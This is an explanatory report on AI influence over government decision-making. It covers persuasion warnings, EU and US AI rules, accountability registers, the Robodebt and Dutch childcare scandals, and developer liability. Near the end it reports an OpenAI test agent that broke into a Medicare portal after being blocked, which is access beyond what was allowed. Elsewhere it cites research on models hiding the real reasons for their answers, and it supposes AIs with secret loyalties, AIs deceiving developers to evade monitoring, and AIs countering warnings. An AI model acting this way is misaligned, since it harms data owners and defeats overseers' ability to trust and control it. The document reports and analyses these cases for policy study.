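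The tutorial lowered the odds of persuasion by 42 per cent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If half the untrained people were persuaded, about 37 per cent of the trained ones would be. The result was barely statistically significant, and participants knew that no real money would change hands.

Scores on an AI literacy questionnaire also rose, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade, so the knowledge it measured was not what protected participants. Practice at producing persuasive messages may have helped, as inoculation theory would predict, but Fan and colleagues did not test that explanation. A school system that judges its AI curriculum by exam marks could therefore raise marks without making students harder to mislead.

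Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally obliged organisations that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development" of staff literacy, and specified that organisations need not guarantee any particular level. Legislators cited the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change. The duty covers staff and others who operate AI for the organisation, but not the voters a political chatbot addresses. A ministry could comply by running a course that does not make its officials any harder to persuade.

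### What the AI Act makes operators disclose

The Act's identity disclosure rule, part of Article 50, does reach the public. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and binds providers, the organisations that supply AI systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. According to the Commission, the rule is meant to prevent overreliance and help people trust AI output to the right degree. This kind of disclosure made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, which ended two days before the rule took effect.

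One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, though the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as financial, legal and health advice. Its examples do not include political conversation. Article 50 also requires organisations to label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control, and requires providers to build machine-readable marks into what their systems generate. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that providers had until 2 December 2026 to add those marks to systems already on the market.

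Article 50 does not require providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI when this is already obvious. The Commission's examples include an internal assistant for trained staff who know that they are using AI. The Commission also excludes back-end decision-support systems whose output users can see but not question. A cabinet's AI adviser could fit either description. These exceptions are reasonable because a minister would already know that the adviser is an AI, but Article 50 creates no separate duty to tell the minister what the supplier instructed it to favour.

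The Commission goes further for AI agents and expects them to disclose on whose behalf they act. Someone who learns that an agent represents a property developers' association can guess much about its aims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would build on this kind of rule. They point to the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they used personal data to target people, but does not cover chatbots.

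Identity labels may still be worth having. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr stress that their result covers live conversations with a chatbot, not posts in a social media feed, where readers may not know who or what wrote them. A label can also expose an AI that impersonates a real official. But labels are a poor defence against persuasion, since in the conspiracy-theory study described earlier, AI arguments worked even on people who believed a human was making them.

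### Reach can cancel a warning

A warning changes how far each conversation moves a person, but a campaign's total effect also depends on how many people it talks to:

average effect on the electorate = share of voters reached × average shift among those reached

If a campaign's chatbot reaches 10 per cent of voters and moves each by 12.6 points, the average shift across the whole electorate is 1.26 points. Disclosing the chatbot's intent halves the shift among the voters it reaches to 6.3 points and the average to 0.63. If the campaign responds by reaching 20 per cent of voters, the average returns to 1.26.

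If a warning removes a fraction *r* of the shift a campaign produces, the campaign must multiply its reach by 1/(1 − *r*) to recover it. Orchinik and Rand's 48.1 per cent reduction requires 1.93 times the reach, and an 80 per cent reduction would require five times. A campaign that pays human canvassers might not be able to afford even the smaller increase, but one that uses a chatbot may pay for little more than the computing power to run the extra conversations.

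A campaign cannot always offset the effect of a warning by reaching more people. If the warning halves the shift per voter, a campaign that already talks to over half of all voters has too few left to make up the loss. Warned people may also refuse to talk. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two exchanges before participants could move on, whereas a voter at home can close the window at once. If the warning halved both the shift and the number of people willing to chat, the campaign would have to approach four times as many people to have the same effect.

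If only 40 per cent of a chatbot's users see a warning, a 48 per cent reduction among them becomes about 19 per cent overall. At the YouTube price of $0.05 a view, a government could show a short film to 50 million adults for about $2.5 million, but people would see it weeks or months before they encountered a persuasive AI, whereas participants in the experiments read their warning just before the conversation.

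The same arithmetic applies differently to a minister. Nobody can double the audience of an AI adviser that has only one user, but the adviser can return to the subject every day. None of these experiments measured whether a warning still helps by the twentieth conversation.

### Awareness as political demand

People who understand how an AI might influence a government can also demand limits on it, even if they cannot resist its arguments themselves. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr saw a similar effect on a small scale. Participants who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the identity label had no such effect.

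Opinion polls suggest many Americans already want limits on AI's role in decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on parole, hiring, loans, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. Between 45 and 54 per cent wanted no AI in those decisions at all. About three-quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to evaluate or decide about people. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) reports that in April, 73 per cent of US citizens thought AI tools should not be allowed to recommend how people vote, and 8 per cent thought they should be.

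These figures reflect public views on AI's formal authority more than on its influence. Parole is the clearest government decision in the Rutgers list, and no question covered an AI that helps to write a budget or a law. The public objects most firmly to an AI making the final decision, and a government can satisfy that objection by still requiring a minister's signature. Support for AI in a helping role was higher but still well short of a majority, at 26 per cent for parole and 34 per cent for hiring.

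Demand for regulation seems fairly robust. In the Rutgers survey, 59 per cent of adults wanted strict regulation, including 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans. Trust in AI was much less stable. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats who trusted AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent, while the Republican share rose from 45 to 56 per cent. Learning more about AI would not obviously move the two parties in opposite directions, so party loyalty probably explains much of the change. Gallup (2026) found that Americans as a whole had become less positive about AI after two years of becoming more positive, with the largest decline among young adults.

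This demand is not based on much knowledge of AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 47 per cent of US adults felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI in April 2025, and 45 per cent did in March 2026. When the Rutgers researchers asked people to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, the average score was 48 per cent, about what random guessing between two options would achieve. Daily users scored 49 per cent, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics. This suggests that using AI more will not by itself educate the public about it.

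Many people also doubt that their demands will have any effect. According to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, a majority of every age group shares this doubt. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. Voters also can't object to their government's uses of AI unless they know about them, which is one argument for public registers of those uses.

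### Habit, false labels and hidden slants

People stop noticing a warning they see every day. The Commission calls this "banner blindness" and so advises providers to keep notices proportionate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effect of their disclosure may weaken with repetition, and Fan and colleagues did not test how long the effect of their training lasts. The halved effects therefore apply to a first encounter with a warning, but an official might see the same notice several thousand times a year.

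An operator can also lie. A campaign could publish a harmless set of instructions and run the chatbot on another, and users would be unlikely to notice. When Salvi and colleagues told their shopping chatbot to hide its intent, only 14.6 per cent of users reported any bias. Concealment reduced the share who picked a sponsored book from 61.2 to 40.7 per cent, but that was still nearly double the rate for ordinary search. A false disclosure could be worse than none if it leads people to lower their guard. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit, which requires someone with the power to inspect the system.

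If an AI's slant or goals came from its training, an auditor would find nothing false in its instructions, and an honest intent disclosure would state only that its task is to give impartial advice. A general warning is better suited to this case because it does not require anyone to know the AI's aim. But Orchinik and Rand tested theirs on chatbots that were openly arguing one side. Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings in a setting closer to that of an AI with a slant but no persuasive goal, and the warnings did not reliably help.

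Resistance to persuasion is harmful when the AI is right. Fan and colleagues' training made people less likely to agree to either a would-be swindler's request or an ordinary charity appeal. Trained people showed some signs of discernment, because those who agreed pledged more to the charity and less to the swindler than untrained people did. If a health ministry uses a chatbot to answer worries about vaccines, disclosing its aim could still make the chatbot less effective, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the sponsor's reputation may suffer too. Government officials who distrust every AI output might ignore a correct warning about fraud. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning also makes accurate and useful arguments less persuasive.

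A much more capable AI would strain all of these measures. If it could move unwarned people by 25 points and a warning still halved the effect, warned people would shift about as far as unwarned people do now. It might also try to counter the warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr hid from their chatbot which disclosure each participant had seen, so it could not respond to the disclosure. An AI with that information could admit that it had instructions to persuade, concede the weak points in its case and invite the user to check the rest.

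## Making officials answer for decisions shaped by AI

A warning works only if the official who reads it chooses to be careful. Accountability is meant to reach careless officials too.

### The steps of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from bad publicity to fines and dismissal. A body other than the forum may impose these consequences, as when an ombudsman exposes a mistake and parliament presses the minister to correct it.

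Bovens argues that an official who faces no possible consequences is only handing over information. Publishing documents is not enough for accountability either, because no particular body has to examine them. When accountability works, it also prevents mistakes, because officials who expect hard questions adjust their plans beforehand.

Suppose the deficit plan fails and a parliamentary committee summons the finance minister who signed the AI's one-page brief to defend it. To ask useful questions, the committee has to know that an AI reduced forty options to three, which the minister's signature does not show. If the committee does know, it can ask why the minister rejected the other thirty-seven, but the minister never saw them. It then has to judge how much blame the minister deserves for trusting a system that is usually right. Even if the prime minister sacks the minister, the same AI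 will brief the successor.

### Registers and impact assessments

Governments have focused mostly on the information step. In 2021 the United Kingdom introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool, its purpose and its effect on decisions. They publish the records in a single online repository. The standard has been compulsory for central government since February 2024.

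The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences a decision with public effect, even if it only assists with that decision. A department that uses AI to score benefit claims must therefore publish a record even if an official decides each claim.

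However, the policy's coverage of major decisions is narrow. It covers operational decisions about particular people, organisations or groups. It usually leaves out analytical models that support broad policy-making, and it excludes civil servants' ad hoc use of language models, for example to summarise meetings. The finance minister's brief would probably need no record. A tool that summarises the public's responses to a consultation does need one, even if the summary only later informs a law. The government's own consultation tool, Consult, has a record, and Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that it sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector.

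The number of published records grew from 59 in May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), to 125 by the following spring, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. By the end of 2025, departments had met a target to publish a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025, but the target did not cover the public bodies attached to the departments.

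The departments themselves drew up the list of tools, so this apparent full compliance may be incomplete. Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in use. In the same answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), he said that the standard is a policy and not a law. The government enforces it by requiring a team to commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* accepts a plan to publish in place of a record. The funding check does not apply when an official consults a chatbot that the department already pays for, because that needs no new money.

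Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system goes live and to publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that scores the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels require further steps, such as outside review and fuller explanations, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. Unlike a register, which may only describe a finished tool, the questionnaire makes officials consider possible harm while they can still change the design, but the department answers the questions itself.

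The Directive also shares the British standard's main gap, because it concerns administrative decisions about individual clients. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* describes a system that the immigration department uses to speed up routine, low-risk applications for work permits. The Directive suits a system like that, but it does not cover an AI that helps write immigration law. The published assessments also cover far from all of the government's use of AI. Ottawa's first federal register of AI systems, released in November 2025, had more than 400 entries, compared with a few dozen published assessments, although many of the registered systems do jobs such as translation and may not need one.

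Australian agencies have done worse on the more basic duty of disclosing automation. Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four disclosed doing so. One of the others had stated publicly that it did not use AI without human oversight, yet its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could still be true, since a fee calculator need not be AI, but readers could not have learned from it that fees were automated. A separate study reported in ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) found that many departments' compulsory AI statements were hard to find or contained little information.

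### Access to a minister's prompts

Registers describe tools, but a committee investigating one decision needs to know what someone asked the AI and what it answered. In Britain, the public can in principle request both. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, confirms that when staff of a public authority use AI for work, the prompts and output fall under the Freedom of Information Act. If the tool stores past conversations, the authority must search it, according to the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. Officials cannot withhold the AI's answer on the grounds that it was wrong.

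Requests for ministers' chatbot records have had mixed results. *New Scientist* asked for the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and his department refused because the history included personal material. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that the department released the records after the magazine narrowed its request to official use. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In March 2025 another requester sought the same records for four of his fellow ministers. DSIT (2025), Kyle's department, confirmed that it held them but refused to release them, saying the request was too burdensome.

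Other requests have produced no records. Tech.eu reports that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* reports no logged visits by ministers on government devices, but the government keeps those logs for only six months. British law also exempts material on government policymaking when secrecy serves the public interest better than disclosure, and that exemption would probably apply to a request about a budget or a bill.

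American rules on disclosing officials' AI use vary by state. A reporter in Washington state obtained thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT conversations, and many of the resulting documents lacked the AI label that state guidelines require. In Pennsylvania, the state's open records office mostly sided with the governor, who had refused a similar request on the grounds that the chats were working notes and internal deliberations. The governor's policy is meant to keep people in charge, so it allows generative AI only for drafts that a person then reviews. WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026) points out that if staff obey the policy, most of what they do with AI counts as drafting and stays secret. No federal appeals court had ruled on chatbot histories when the National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* surveyed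 the law. It says disclosure will probably depend on whether an agency controls and uses the records, which makes an official's personal account the hardest case.

Even full access to ministers' chats would not reveal most of AI's influence on their decisions. A minister who never uses a chatbot still reads briefs from officials who do. The Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office built an AI tool to search the statute book for reporting and consultation duties, as part of an effort to find disproportionate ones. The Attorney General, Lord Hermer, said in June 2026 that the tool does not assess whether a duty is useful, according to a second *Government Departments* exchange on Parallel Parliament (2026). But a duty that the tool misses may never be discussed.

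AI can also shape the answers that officials give to those who hold them to account. Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026) records that ministers answer thousands of written questions from members of Parliament, and that the government keeps no data on how many of these answers its staff research or draft with AI. A committee could question a minister about an AI's advice and receive a reply that the same AI wrote.

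### Reasons that came from an AI

If the committee obtains everything and asks the minister to justify the plan, the minister can read out the AI's reasons, but those may not be what produced the recommendation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, changed its answer to follow a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases, its explanation could look sensible while omitting the deciding factor.

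The evidence behind a recommendation can also depend on technical choices that nobody thinks to justify. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as the wording of the instructions. All eight matched human coders between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent of the time, yet 24.3 per cent of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. One MP had asked for help for women facing violence from their partners and described a local refuge in financial crisis. GPT-4o filed the question under law and crime in five set-ups and under social welfare in three.

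The same five topics were the most common in every set-up, but the top two changed places in three of them. If a minister tells Parliament that AI analysis identified the public's main concern, that finding could therefore depend on a contractor's choice of prompt. Asking the same model again is a weak check, because for 191 questions all eight set-ups agreed with one another but disagreed with the human coders. Yorke tested one older model on one task and did not observe any real decision, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

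A civil servant's explanation can also be a rationalisation, but an AI is easier to examine in one respect. A committee can rerun the model with only the growth forecast changed and see whether the recommendation stays the same, whereas it cannot ask an official to forget last year and advise again. This requires the exact model, instructions and documents, and Yorke's experience suggests that such records are easily lost. The raw outputs were lost when a cloud environment was deleted, and because the later runs did not use a fixed version of the model, Yorke could not fully separate the effects of the set-up from changes over time.

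Legal duties to explain help little with the largest decisions. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, as Yorke notes, but a budget is not a decision about one person. For budgets and laws, the duty to give reasons is mostly political, so how fully officials must explain themselves depends on how hard people question them.

### Whom to blame

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harms for which no one is responsible. People are normally held responsible only for outcomes they could have foreseen and controlled, but neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict everything it will do once it has learned from new data. It would therefore be unfair to blame either of them, and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias thought society had to either accept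 this gap or do without such machines.

Critics reply that a person can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular error. A ministry that installs a system it cannot predict has chosen to take that risk, and the law already makes employers pay for mistakes their staff make at work. Political accountability also does not require personal guilt. Ministers in many countries answer for errors by officials they have never met, and Bovens's definition requires only that someone must explain and may face consequences. A ruling in Albania likewise leaves responsibility with the competent public body when an AI is involved.

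These replies deal with much of Matthias's problem, but a rule that names who must answer for a decision does not give that person an explanation for it. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) similarly separates the lack of a culpable person from the lack of an official able to account for a decision to the public. More capable AI could also bring back the original gap. Forums tend to ask whether an official acted reasonably. If an AI adviser is right 95 times in 100, following it is reasonable, so nobody is at fault the five times it is wrong. An official who overrules it and turns out to be wrong cannot use its record as a defence.

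Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of the cases in her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to think it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Official accounts nonetheless put much of the blame on the operators.

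In a ministry, the junior analyst who checks the AI's forecasts under deadline pressure and initials the file is the person most likely to be blamed for errors they had little power to prevent. The minister fits this description less well because they could have chosen another system or commissioned a second opinion. Elish's cases show that this pattern occurs, but not how often. British transparency records may reduce the danger slightly because, as Yorke notes, they name an accountable role rather than an individual. The drawback is that the role may have changed hands several times before anyone asks who was responsible.

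### Robodebt

Two scandals show how well the whole sequence, from information to consequences, works in practice. Both involved government systems far simpler than today's language models, let alone an AGI.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the welfare agency divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight of the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits while out of work for the other six, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. The agency then demanded repayment of benefits that the person had properly received, unless they could find old payslips to prove what they had earned and when.

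Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging income to calculate welfare debts did not comply with the law. A Royal Commission later found that departments had misled the Ombudsman about the scheme in 2017. That same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, correctly ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal or change course, and few people learned of such rulings because the tribunal did not publish them.

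The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that one such debt was unlawful, more than four years after the scheme began. In 2021 a judge of that court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Besides refunds, the government paid A$112 million in compensation and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million, all from taxpayers' money.

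Individuals faced much lighter consequences. Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to cabinet, became prime minister in 2018. The Royal Commission found in 2023 that he had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times, but it could not punish those who had already left, including two former department heads.

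The Royal Commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. In January 2026 the government was still developing its response, according to iTnews' *OAIC calls on federal agencies to be transparent on ADM use*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score benefit applications by risk, and one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they received no explanation of the scores. The worst harm came from a rule made by people, under which a parent who had made a small mistake could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

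In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the bodies meant to hold officials to account were part of the problem. The national ombudsman called for compensation for several hundred families in 2017 but had no power to order it. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before reversing itself in October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers.

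The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte, the prime minister, won the election two months later and formed a new government. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which moved public money from one part of the state to another. The government offered each wronged family at least €30,000, at a total cost of billions of euros, but many families were still waiting for a full settlement in 2025.

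Neither case closely resembles a cabinet taking advice from an AI. Anyone with a calculator could reproduce a Robodebt error, yet it took more than four years to stop the scheme. The victims also knew the state had acted against them, because it sent them letters demanding money. If an AI's flawed forecast leads a government to build too few hospitals, the people harmed receive no such notice. Budgets, however, have organised opponents who study them from the first day, whereas parents facing the tax authority were often alone. That scrutiny may catch a bad policy quickly, but it will not necessarily uncover the AI's part in it.

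### What an enforceable arrangement needs

Both governments had courts, ombudsmen and parliaments, but no way for an early finding to stop the system. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that a forum must be able to demand information, discuss it with those responsible and impose sanctions, including for a refusal to answer. Kun adds that the process should lead to changes in the AI, a step most accounts leave out. This would address cases where a minister is sacked but the AI that advised them remains in use.

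Kun's model is Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215. It named a forum of 25 barons, let any four of them bring a complaint to the king, and allowed the barons to use force if he offered no redress. The Pope annulled the charter within weeks, civil war followed, and later versions dropped these provisions. Kun does not draw this lesson, but a sanction that means war is too drastic for correcting ordinary errors. Bringing down a cabinet has something of the same defect.

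Suspending the tool would be a more practical sanction. If Carney's ruling had automatically halted income averaging until a higher court considered it, Robodebt might have ended in 2017. Automatic suspension would also have helped teachers in Houston, where the school district used a company's secret algorithm to help decide dismissals and bonuses. Not even the district could find out how the algorithm produced its scores, and Kun reports that about a decade passed before a court case brought by the teachers ended its use. But a government can suspend a tool only if it can manage without it. If a ministry can no longer write a budget without AI, a committee that suspends the ministry's AI would harm the whole country.

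Kun considers discussion the most neglected part of accountability. Even in a successful audit of the hiring company pymetrics, the auditors gathered information, judged it and published the result without a real debate between the two sides. To hold such a debate with a minister, a committee would need its own technical staff, access to the stored model and documents, and enough time to test the minister's answers. Few parliaments have these. Kun's chapter is a conceptual argument with a handful of cases, so it identifies the missing parts of accountability but doesn't show that adding them would improve a government's decisions.

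Disclosing the AI's recommendations could increase its influence. Ministers would have to explain why they rejected advice that parliament can read, but could simply cite it if they followed it. Published expert advice already has this effect. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without a forecast from its independent fiscal watchdog, and the forecast's absence added to the alarm in financial markets. This pressure is useful when the advice is sound, but it is just as strong on a minister who has correctly noticed that the AI is wrong. A committee could reduce it by requiring ministers to record their own reasons before they see the recommendation, and by questioning those who agree with the AI as closely as those who do not.

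## Making developers answer for the systems they supply

If training biases an AI model, only its developer can correct the fault at its source. A parliament can dismiss a finance minister for following the model's bad advice, but other governments would still be using a faulty model. Twenty finance ministries could receive the same biased advice on the same day, and each might take the others' similar conclusions as confirmation.

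The developer also holds information that no minister has, including the training data, the records of which answers it rewarded, and any instructions it added before delivery. Kun observes that a forum can often get detailed information only if the party it is questioning cooperates. Carmakers have to let approved mechanics inspect their cars, but Kun finds that neither law nor the market reliably puts similar pressure on AI companies. Legislators have since begun to apply such pressure.

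### Safety frameworks and incident reports

The United States has no federal statute on the subject, so three states have written their own. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the model for the other two. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, report "critical safety incidents", and normally report to the state every three months on risks from using their models internally.

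Illinois's SB 315 and the final version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) copy most of this. The table compares them with the two main European instruments.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who receives what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | New model or critical safety incident | Public: framework and risk summaries. Office of Emergency Services: incident report within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
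| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | Public: same. Office in the Department of Financial Services: incident report within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same, plus a yearly audit | Public: same, plus redacted audit. Emergency management agency: incident report within 72 hours, redacted audit | Same as New York |
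| EU AI Act and code of practice | Model with "systemic risk", or serious incident | AI Office: framework, model report, and incident report within 2 to 15 days | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Product Liability Directive, due in national law by 9 December 2026 | Defective product that harms a person | Courts: evidence they order the maker to disclose | Compensation, with no ceiling |

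SB 53 requires companies to follow frameworks that they write themselves, so the duty is only as strict as they make it. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The law therefore gives companies some reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

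Suppose a developer has secretly instructed the finance minister's AI to favour one contractor. The three state laws would probably not cover this. They concern catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A slanted budget may cost a country far more than $1 billion, but the loss is spread over years and is not damage to property. The AI also has not escaped its developer's control, because it is following the developer's instructions.

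An AI with a goal of its own comes a little closer to being reportable. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A regulator could argue that any model that hides its goals from its developer meets that condition, though a company's lawyers would dispute this.

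Safeguards may be weakest for AI systems that advise the federal government. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

### Independent audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor gets access to all necessary materials, then reports on whether the company has complied with the law's framework section, how good its internal controls are, and what it should improve.

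State officials will see less than the auditor. Before sending the report to the state, the company may make any redactions it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version, although the company must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

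An auditor can confirm that a company ran every test it promised without learning whether its model gives fair advice on budgets. A developer could change this by including tests for secret loyalties in its framework, as part of its work on loss of control. The audit would then cover them without a change in the law. But a company that had planted a loyalty would be the least likely to include such tests voluntarily.

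### The European code and harmful manipulation

European rules address the problem much more directly. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, falls into this category. In July 2025 the European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which offers companies one way to meet these duties. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess. Three resemble those on the American list. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which the code describes as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", a group that plainly includes finance ministers.

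Signatories must assess how far a model could do this, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and report their reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the underlying duties. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which would matter to it far more than California's $1 million.

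The code still has gaps. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, though companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's duties. Each company assesses its own model. The word "strategic" implies that somebody, or the model itself, has an aim, so the definition probably doesn't cover an accidental bias from the training data. A company looking for exceptional powers of manipulation could also easily overlook a mild, steady preference for one contractor.

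The Act also bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to push people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, where significant harm is likely. Fines can reach 7 per cent of worldwide turnover or €35 million. A system secretly instructed to mislead a minister could well break this rule. A regulator would have to prove the technique, its effect on the minister's decision and the likely harm, which is hardest when the AI simply left out an option. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it largely does not apply to advice on whether to go to war.

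### Liability to the people harmed

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Those powers would be very useful against a developer that wanted to conceal a defect.

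But the directive compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A ministry cannot claim under it, and a pensioner whose income falls because of a slanted budget has suffered none of these harms.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a developer's or user's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal was a loss for people wronged by automated benefits systems. It mattered less for political advice, because claimants would still have had to show a loss that national law compensates, and the effects of a badly chosen budget rarely qualify.

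### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how much a government may depend on a developer to learn what the developer's AI has done. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test. After failing to get unpublished data from one health agency, it tried a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent broke in and read non-public files. The files contained aggregate statistics and file names, with no sign of patient records, and ministers called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

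Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, found the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

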